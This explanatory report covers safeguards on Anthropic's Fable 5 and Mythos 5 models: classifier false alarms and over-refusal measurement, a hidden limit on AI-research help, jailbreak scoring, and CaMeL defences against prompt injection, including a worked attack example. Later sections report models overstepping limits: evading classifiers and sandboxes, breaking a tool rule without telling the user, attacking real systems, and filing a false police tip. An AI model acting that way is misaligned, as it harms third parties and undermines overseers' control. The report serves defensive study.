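The episode also showed a weakness in releasing one model under two names. The reported bypass affected only Fable 5, because Mythos 5 had no cyber block to get around, yet the order covered both, so cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5 as well. The government did distinguish between the two when it restored access, approving the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, while foreign members of Project Glasswing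 had to wait. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Fable 5 returned with another classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had set its classifiers from the start to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" means that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique was a jailbreak of this kind, so the fix made the model less useful in order to stop something unlikely to be dangerous.

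Part of the problem was that Anthropic and the government had no common standard for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons are right. An agreed scale would have given both parties something more specific to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed, though it would not have prevented the order.

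### What the false alarms cost

At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5, so the handicap made almost no difference to most customers, and they got a much better programming model than any Anthropic had previously offered to the public.

The fallback rate differs greatly between users, which the average does not show. Suppose a company's staff hold 1,000 sessions with Fable 5, 40 of them by biologists. If all 40 fall back to Opus 4.8 and no others do, the company's rate is 4 per cent, even though the biologists have hardly used Fable 5 at all. The average also predates the July classifier, which made false alarms more common.

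False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

- harmful requests flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999
- harmful share of all flagged requests: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

In this example, the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time, yet 99 of every 100 people who trigger it meant no harm. A wider safety margin flags even more harmless people. Most of the people flagged deserve an answer, which is a good reason to answer with a weaker model instead of refusing.

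Biology queries were the worst affected. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all of them blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of questions that triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8 as sometimes comically broad. Patients asking about their symptoms and students asking about cells could both be redirected. Anthropic argued that the alternative, delaying the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier, would have been worse for everyone who did not need the model for biology.

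By August, Anthropic had improved the classifier by rewriting the rules that define which content to block, asking experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retraining it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now get through, as do many clinical questions from doctors.

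Professional biologists gained little from the change. Fable 5 continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. Better training data may not solve this, because harmless and harmful projects can require the same work, and a classifier can't verify who is asking or why. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

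Cybersecurity users had to wait until September for looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the new model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Some of that reduction comes from allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Some may only reverse the extra false alarms that Anthropic introduced in July, but this is unclear because the company did not publish the rates before and after each change. Fable 5.1 still redirected requests for penetration testing, exploit-writing and vulnerability searches in compiled programs to the Opus models.

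The two forms differ only in their classifiers, so gaps between their scores on ordinary benchmarks also show the classifiers' effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. That is a substantial loss, though benchmarks may contain more security tasks than most programmers' work does. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Anthropic scored both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 zero on any task where the safeguards intervened.

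Common tests of excessive caution can miss this kind of loss. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused only 0.01 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when developers accessed it directly. But an answer from Opus 4.8 is not a refusal, so the refusal rate does not show how often Fable 5 itself answers, which a customer who pays for it would want to know.

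There is little evidence from outside Anthropic about how useful the model was after its return. Within days, some users reported that it had become worse. More frequent fallbacks could explain this, because a programmer whose debugging session moves to Opus 4.8 gets a weaker model. But people also report declines in models that haven't changed, and such complaints can't show how often the classifier was responsible.

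### Who gets the unblocked forms

Trusted access is meant to help people whose work the classifiers interrupt. Cyber defenders got access first, because members of Project Glasswing could move straight from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Anthropic had already decided to extend the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but after the export-control episode it had to coordinate any expansion with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it.

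The biology form took longer than Anthropic had planned. In June, the company said that some researchers would be able to join in the coming weeks. Later in the summer, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results that the company's own staff had achieved with Mythos and Opus models, and noted that the company's most capable model still blocked life sciences research tasks. On 1 September, 12 weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it runs with the government.

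Members of that programme use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards but all other safeguards in place. The name "Mythos" therefore no longer refers to a single set of capabilities. A vaccine laboratory and a security company can both have Mythos 5.1 but be unable to use it for each other's work. Separating access in this way is sensible because it limits the damage if one customer misuses the model or loses control of an account, and it requires no further training.

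Anthropic also offers some of the restricted ability without giving customers direct access to the model. Claude Security, a product for its business customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers cannot direct the model to attack something else. This suits a company that wants secure software, but not a professional penetration tester, who needs to try unexpected things.

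Unlike a classifier, vetting can use information that does not appear in a request, such as where someone works. But it is slow and favours established organisations. An independent researcher, or a laboratory in a country without an agreement, may have an equally good reason to use the model but a much smaller chance of getting access.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept this design for its next release on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public form. The price of both forms fell to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps still send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although the newer Opus 5.5 was already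 available. Each release of Fable therefore widens the gap between the model people pay for and the one that answers flagged requests.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply for the unblocked form through separate verification programmes, and the security programme also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Data is still stored for 30 days by default, but Anthropic is replacing this in stages with a system that runs the same monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This should remove one of the main objections from businesses.

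On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, a small difference that Anthropic attributes to tasks on which the safeguard classifiers intervened. This difference can't be compared directly with the five-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

OpenAI appears to have a specialised cyber version of its own leading model. In the comparison table for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic lists a score of 61 per cent on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage network attacks, for a model called GPT-6 Cyber. This score is in the column for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, much as Mythos 5.2's score of 76.3 per cent is in the column for Fable 5.2. The two scores don't show which model is better at hacking, because they come from different sets of tasks. The table also doesn't show whether GPT-6 Cyber has the same weights as Astra with fewer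 safeguards, as Mythos does with Fable, or whether it had further training in security. Anthropic lists no cybersecurity score and no specialised version for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

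## Hidden limits on AI development work in Claude Fable 5

When a request about hacking or biology triggers Fable 5's classifiers, the user learns that a weaker model has taken over. At launch, however, Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier language models, the most advanced kind, and that users would not be able to tell. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced such a silent intervention. The company gave up the secrecy the next day.

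### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic removed its original description of the limit when it revised the card on 11 June, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, quotes it in full. The limit covered work such as designing AI chips, building systems that prepare pretraining data, and spreading a training run across many machines. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at these figures, and the revised card omits them.

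Fable 5 would still answer the affected requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful. It named three methods as examples:

- **Changing the prompt.** The system alters the text that reaches the model. It could, for instance, add an instruction to keep the answer general.
- **Steering vectors.** The system adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it works: new activations = original activations + s × v. Here v is a direction associated with some trait, such as giving poor answers on a subject, and s sets how strongly to push. Le and colleagues used a similar adjustment to bring out hidden skills, whereas Anthropic would use it to suppress one.
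- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning.** The developer trains a small add-on, such as a LoRA adapter, to make the model worse at building language models. The system would load it only for the affected requests.

None of these methods changes the main weights, so Anthropic could apply the handicap to one request and lift it for the next. Like a password-locked model, Fable 5 would have the skill without showing it. Anthropic did not say which methods it used or how much worse the answers became.

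### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but such terms do little to restrain the companies most willing to break them.

There was some evidence that the model could speed up AI development work. In one test, Anthropic asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, achieved an average speed-up of 69.6 times, compared with 32.6 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of more than four times.

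The effect on real research was much smaller. Anthropic judged in June that AI was speeding up its overall progress by well under a factor of two, and helping mostly with engineering rather than deciding what to research. thezvi saw a tension between this judgement and the new safeguard, since Anthropic considered the model too weak to cross its own danger threshold for automated research but strong enough to keep from rivals. The two positions are compatible, because help too modest to transform a leading company's research might still let a less careful competitor catch up. But Anthropic was acting on a risk it could not measure well. In February, its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low and called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat".

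Anthropic had also written in an essay that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier AI development. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company would not pause alone, because that would let the least cautious developers catch up. By limiting what others could do with Fable 5, Anthropic could slow their work while continuing its own.

After the limit became controversial, Anthropic added a national-security reason for it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries improve their chips. The original description of the limit mentioned chip design but not national security.

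### The case for secrecy

When a block is visible, an attacker can change a few words, try again and gradually learn which requests are blocked. The UK AI Security Institute has published an automated version of this attack, called boundary-point jailbreaking, which improves its prompts according to whether the classifier flags them. To withstand such probing, a developer has to block a wider range of requests, including more that are harmless. A hidden limit gives the attacker no clear signal. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that hiding the limit allowed it to aim the limit more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

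*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that if secrecy works so well, it is odd that Anthropic did not use it against hacking and biological weapons. A commenter on the essay argued that a Chinese laboratory would need only a few hours to learn to recognise weakened answers. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen Fable 5's full ability would have nothing to compare those answers with.

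The first commenter is probably closer to the truth about well-funded rivals. Results in AI engineering, such as the speed of a training program, are often easy to measure, and a company could give the same job to several models. If Fable 5 did worse than the cheaper Opus 4.8, the company would have good reason to suspect a hidden limit. Secrecy would have worked better against small groups that couldn't afford such comparisons, but they are also the least likely to build a frontier model.

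### What the critics objected to

Many researchers objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects) that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He accepted Anthropic's right to use its visible filters, and asked why it had not used a visible one for AI research too.

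Users could lose trust in far more answers than Anthropic meant to weaken. thezvi gave the example of users worrying about 3 per cent of their queries when the limit affected 0.03 per cent, so that they would suspect about 99 unaffected answers for every weakened one. He concluded that a visible limit would be less disruptive even if it triggered ten times as often.

Safety researchers were among those affected, because studying how a model works or how to train it safely can look much like developing one. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that almost none of its author's friends in the field could tell, when asked, whether their work would trigger the limit. The essay warns that users can't report false alarms they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers. Anthropic could also have widened the limit without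 anyone outside the company noticing.

Hidden limits are a particular problem for people who test models. If Fable 5 did badly on a test of AI engineering, the tester couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had suppressed it. Visible limits also complicate testing, but testers can see when they apply. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2 per cent on a graduate-level science test when it counted answers from Opus 4.8, and at 55.6 per cent when it counted refusals as failures. Vals AI could publish both scores because it knew which questions Fable 5 had refused.

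Other critics thought Anthropic was using safety to protect its business. Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the limit would hinder people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told reporters that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research.

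Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path. He said it could use its best model to advance the frontier while hindering everyone else, which would also increase its power over them. He proposed that the company with the top model should let others use it for frontier research but not do so itself, and said that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That is mistaken, because a close rival could use the model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier before the rule applied to the rival. His complaint about power is stronger, since Anthropic was using Mythos 5 extensively in its own work.

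thezvi agreed that the secrecy was a serious mistake but defended Anthropic's wish to keep its product from helping competitors. He added that every AI company already suppresses some kinds of answers in ways users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. That is true, but such training normally affects everyone who uses the model. Under Anthropic's policy, two customers could pay for the same model and get different levels of effort, with no way to find out.

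### The reversal and its cost

Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday. Late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as hacking requests already did, and users could report mistakes. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

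Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers, but did not estimate how many. One LessWrong user reported that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking and trying to correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The limit interrupted legitimate work, but the user thought the work was still good and would not have noticed the change of model without the notice.

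The fallback may also be a weaker handicap than the training-speed test suggests. Opus 4.8 did worse on that test than the older Opus 4.7, which achieved a 50.7-fold speed-up, because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so a customer who kept telling it to continue might get considerably more help.

### Mythos 5's concerns

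Anthropic also assesses the welfare of its models, in case they have experiences that matter morally. Early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated failures in Mythos 5's reasoning and what looked like distress. Anthropic then looked for signs of distress in the model's behaviour and activations, and found no increase with the version of the limit it launched.

Mythos 5 raised various concerns in interviews about the safeguards, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by the launch. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos*, one concern was about the welfare effects of modifying the model while it runs, and Mythos 5 asked Anthropic to apply its welfare process to such changes. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that replaced the hidden limit but still had some concerns about it.

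thezvi doubts that the launched version caused no distress and suspects that Anthropic's measurements missed it, but he offers no measurements of his own. The model's statements are also uncertain evidence, and Mythos 5 itself repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against its internal states. The reasoning failures are easier to interpret. They suggest that weakening one skill while a model runs can disrupt its thinking more broadly, which would make the variant less useful whether or not it can suffer.

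### Forethought's proposal for models that can't do AI research

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a similar handicap on a much larger scale. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents the proposal as work in progress. Under many earlier plans, a single international project would carry out all frontier AI development. Forethought would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a set amount of computation and aim to produce either AI that can "meaningfully automate" AI engineering, research or chip design, or AI that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

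Forethought considers AI research the most worrying capability because AI that fully automated it could improve faster and faster, leaving people little time to respond. Under its proposal, companies could still sell powerful models for other purposes, and governments would encourage models that help with forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race because they would share in these benefits. The proposal would also address part of Howard's complaint because an international body would control the models that can do AI research, rather than one company.

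A reader of the proposal objected that the forbidden capability would be hard to define clearly. Mythos 5 shows why. In June, Anthropic said the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and the evaluation group METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. But the model could make a training program run about 70 times faster, and people may disagree about whether that counts as meaningful automation.

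It is also unclear which skills a developer would remove. Most of the help Anthropic got from its models was with engineering, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. The skills needed to run a training program across thousands of chips are also useful for running a weather simulation. Anthropic's Opus models became better at hacking even when the company withheld practice tasks, and AI engineering is probably closer to ordinary programming than exploit-writing is. A developer could try to remove research judgement instead, such as the ability to choose a promising experiment. But that judgement is also useful for forecasting and policy analysis, which Forethought wants to encourage.

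Forethought replies that a rule can be enforceable without a precise definition. Financial fraud is illegal even though legislators can't list every form it takes. Only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs, so the international project could test their models regularly during training and place supervisors inside the companies. Violators would risk being exposed by whistleblowers and facing severe penalties, including prison, while companies that obeyed could still make large profits.

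A rule about aims is a good answer to deliberate cheating, because investigators could look for training tasks in AI research or internal messages about automating it. It is less convincing when the skill appears without anyone aiming for it, as hacking skill apparently did in the Opus models, because the rule would allow such a model. A rule about abilities would depend on tests that can measure them. METR said that its tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic. Resident supervisors could get more of all three, but they would still need harder tests.

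The incentive to obey also depends on how much programming ability the permitted models keep. Programming is one of the main uses of these models, so a rule that made them much worse at it would make obeying less profitable and cheating more tempting.

Forethought acknowledges that it may be too hard to stop outsiders from fine-tuning a permitted model into a prohibited one, or to cover every dangerous capability. It argues that the benefits of helpful AI could still justify a small increase in risk. That risk would be harder to accept for an open-weight model that already programs well, because only a little extra training might restore the missing skill, and that training could fall far below the threshold at which the rule applies.

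## Copies of a model with fewer permissions

A developer can also leave a model's skills intact and limit each copy's permissions. One copy might be able to edit a company's billing software but not open the customer database. Another might be able to read the database but have no internet connection, and a third might be able to order up to £200 of office supplies a month. All three have the same weights. The developer doesn't have to separate dangerous skills from useful ones, which is the main difficulty in limiting a model's ability at hacking or AI research. A copy without a network connection can't break into another company's computers, however good it is at hacking.

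Permission limits are mainly for agents, which work by calling tools. A tool is software that does one job when the model calls it, such as opening a file, sending an email or making a payment. Permission limits restrict the model's actions but not its answers. A copy with no tools can still explain to a user how to grow a virus, so a developer worried about that needs another handicap, such as a classifier that blocks the subject.

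### The least access that will do the job

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out principles for designing secure computers, including least privilege, which gives programs and users only the access they need. For example, a program that prints sales reports can read the sales figures but can't change them, even if it has a bug or an intruder takes control of it. The designer doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, because the same restriction limits the damage from both accidents and attacks.

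Agents are harder to limit than a program that prints reports because people value them for working out their own way to do a job, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes setting limits at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the agent passes to the tool (such as a recipient or an amount of money), how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can give another agent.

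Common practice is much looser. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who connects an agent to the code-hosting site GitHub with a standard access token. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them on every project the programmer can open. In 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer permissions would have been enough, 6 of 11 agents still chose a more powerful one over 30 per cent of the time.

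### How CaMeL divides an assistant in two

An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and also send messages, which makes it a target for *prompt injection*. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in text the agent will read, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or filter them out of incoming text, but neither defence is guaranteed to work, because both depend on a model detecting the attack.

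CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on permissions instead. It develops an earlier idea of Simon Willison's and has three parts:

- The **planner** is a copy of the model that reads the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. It never sees emails, web pages or any other untrusted text.
- The **reader** is a second copy that extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools.
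- The **interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the planner's program, calls the tools and checks each call against rules.

The two copies can have the same weights. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 for both in one experiment in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. One copy can choose actions but can't read the mail, and the other can read the mail but can't act.

Suppose that a user asks the assistant to send the 2027 budget to the accountant whose address is in Tom's latest email. The planner writes something like this:

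```
note    = latest_email(sender = "Tom")
address = reader("Find the accountant's address", note)
budget  = open_file("Budget 2027")
send_email(to = address, attachment = budget)
```

Suppose an attacker has got into Tom's account, and the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it as "note" without showing it to the planner. The reader may follow the malicious instruction, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as "address". The inbox isn't forwarded, because the program has no line that does this and the email can't add one.

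A cleverer attacker would leave the plan alone and replace the accountant's address with their own. The program would then run exactly as written and send the budget to the wrong person. Dividing the model in two doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also tracks data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter attaches two labels to every value, its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). When the program combines two values, a and b, the result keeps all the sources of both but only the readers they share:

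sources(result) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

A rule for sending email might require every recipient to be among the permitted readers of the attachment. If the user has already shared the budget with the accountant, the accountant's real address passes this check and the attacker's fails. If the user hasn't shared it yet, both addresses fail, and the assistant has to ask for approval. The rule therefore interrupts some legitimate work, and a user who gets too many requests may start approving them without checking them.

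Researchers have tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work, such as handling email and payments, while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

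### What CaMeL does not protect against

CaMeL tracks where information came from but cannot verify that it is true. If the user asks for a summary of Tom's email, the attacker can still make the summary false. An email can also influence a choice that the planner has written into its program. If the plan is "if the invoice is overdue, pay it", whoever writes the email decides whether the payment goes ahead, unless a rule on payments stops it.

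Some requests don't fit CaMeL's design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever Tom's email says, the email would have to determine the plan, which CaMeL prevents. The assistant must either refuse or let the planner read the email and lose that protection.

The design also assumes that the user is honest and that the planner does what the user wants. A criminal who asks for something harmful gets a plan for doing it. A misaligned planner could write a harmful program, and the interpreter would stop only the calls that broke a rule. The rules still offer some protection, because they apply even if the planner is misaligned, but somebody has to write them, and that takes considerable judgement. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), for example, describes an access-control system that labels every tool and rates reading or deleting email as highly sensitive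 but sending it as only moderately sensitive. A company mainly worried about leaked documents might rate sending higher.

### When one agent gives orders to another

Many newer products use several agents, with a coordinator assigning work to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a team of agents can be insecure even if every member uses CaMeL. They built a team with one agent that searched a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and a coordinator. They hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider, then asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack.

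The attack did not change the plans that the database agent and the coordinator followed. But the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which still contained the hidden instruction. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted because the coordinator was its user, and it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, since text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

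Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The messaging agent's planner reads only the instruction to send a summary to Julie, while its interpreter holds the summary itself. They tested this with five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
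| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Giving each agent its own CaMeL had already stopped nearly every attack in the benchmark, which left Multi-CaMeL little to improve. The better argument for Multi-CaMeL is a theoretical result by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They show that, under mild assumptions, outside text can change the plan of any team whose agents each have their own CaMeL if the team has a tool that returns untrusted data. An attacker who knows this can target the weakness, as the researchers did with the job applicants. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. More capable models are presumably better at writing a workable plan without seeing the data it will handle.

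### Teaching agents to ask for less

A limit enforced by outside software holds whatever the model does, but it doesn't help the model choose well. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) makes this point and describes an experiment in which some agents see a power rating beside each tool, such as 3 out of 10 for a tool that writes data and 8 for one that administers a system. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) instead tries instructing agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. It also proposes training agents to tolerate temporary failures and to use stronger permissions only as a last resort.

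Such measures can save tasks that would fail under a strict limit alone, because an agent that starts with the permitted tool never runs into the block. They can't replace the limit, since an agent may disregard a note or an instruction.

Models have also become much better at resisting prompt injection on their own, which weakens the case for accepting CaMeL's drawbacks. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that attacks from a public competition had a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding against the model in one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance within 15 attempts. But an attacker who can keep trying does better. In a coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on. Only 0.56 per cent of the attempts worked, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios.

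Anthropic's products add a check on incoming text, and some also have a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browsing scenarios, whereas at least one attack succeeded in 11 of them when the model was unprotected. This is an excellent result with little apparent downside for the user. However, both checks are trained to recognise attacks, so a new kind of attack might get past them, whereas CaMeL's interpreter doesn't rely on recognising attacks.

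### Models that met a limit and kept going

Anthropic's reports from 2026 describe models that try to get past restrictions while doing legitimate work, without the outside attacker involved in prompt injection. During internal use of Opus 5 and its early versions, the company's monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. In these attempts, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal.

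That rate is low, at just under 0.01 per cent, but it would still mean nearly 100 attempts a day at a company whose agents produce a million completions daily. Most completions presumably never run into a restriction, so the rate among those that do must be higher. The figure also includes only attempts that the monitoring caught.

In two of the cases, the model was willing to go past a limit, and its success depended on whether the limit was written in its instructions or built into its environment. In the first, instructions specified which tools Opus 5 could use to open web pages. Opus 5 mentioned the rule in its reasoning, argued that it didn't really apply, and broke it without telling the user. In the second, an early version tried to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from other systems. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no flaw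 for it to use.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data it had no permission to use, and in some cases it submitted sensitive forms. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Сизов also reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training insufficient so far for searching the web and operating a computer.

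The company then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. This is a blunt form of least privilege, and it makes realistic tests of web research harder to run. A narrower permission might have prevented some of the harm. An agent has to read web pages to look something up, but it seldom needs to submit forms, and developers could grant the two permissions separately.

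### Misconfiguration and misbehaviour

The most serious cases happened in cybersecurity tests, where the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

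In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued the task recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the record and gave it clearer evidence that it wasn't in a simulation, it mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

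A test by the UK AI Security Institute helps separate the two causes because its internet connection was intentional. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Since then, the institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

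| Cases | Internet access | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Four incidents in tests built by one partner | Open by mistake | Attacked real systems, in most cases after discounting signs that they were real |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Open on purpose | Went beyond the scope of the exercise |
| Websites in the October report | Available for the model's work | Worked around restrictions and submitted forms |

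The misconfiguration explains only the four incidents in the first row. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them, which is almost certainly right, but a more cautious model would also have prevented them by stopping. In the other two rows, the developers or testers had chosen to give the model internet access. The failure in those cases was the model's, though narrower permissions would have limited it.

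For a developer who relies on permission limits, the main risk seems to be setting them up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a search through records of recent internal tests. Where the company had used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it shouldn't have. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes, and models had made use of the gaps. A developer should therefore try to reach forbidden systems from inside the sandbox before starting the agent.

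Anthropic has also added a classifier that watches for models probing the edge of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In the company's tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which examined the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it believed the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. A check on where an action leads is harder to mislead this way. For instance, CaMeL's interpreter checks a recipient against a list and ignores the planner's reasons for choosing it.

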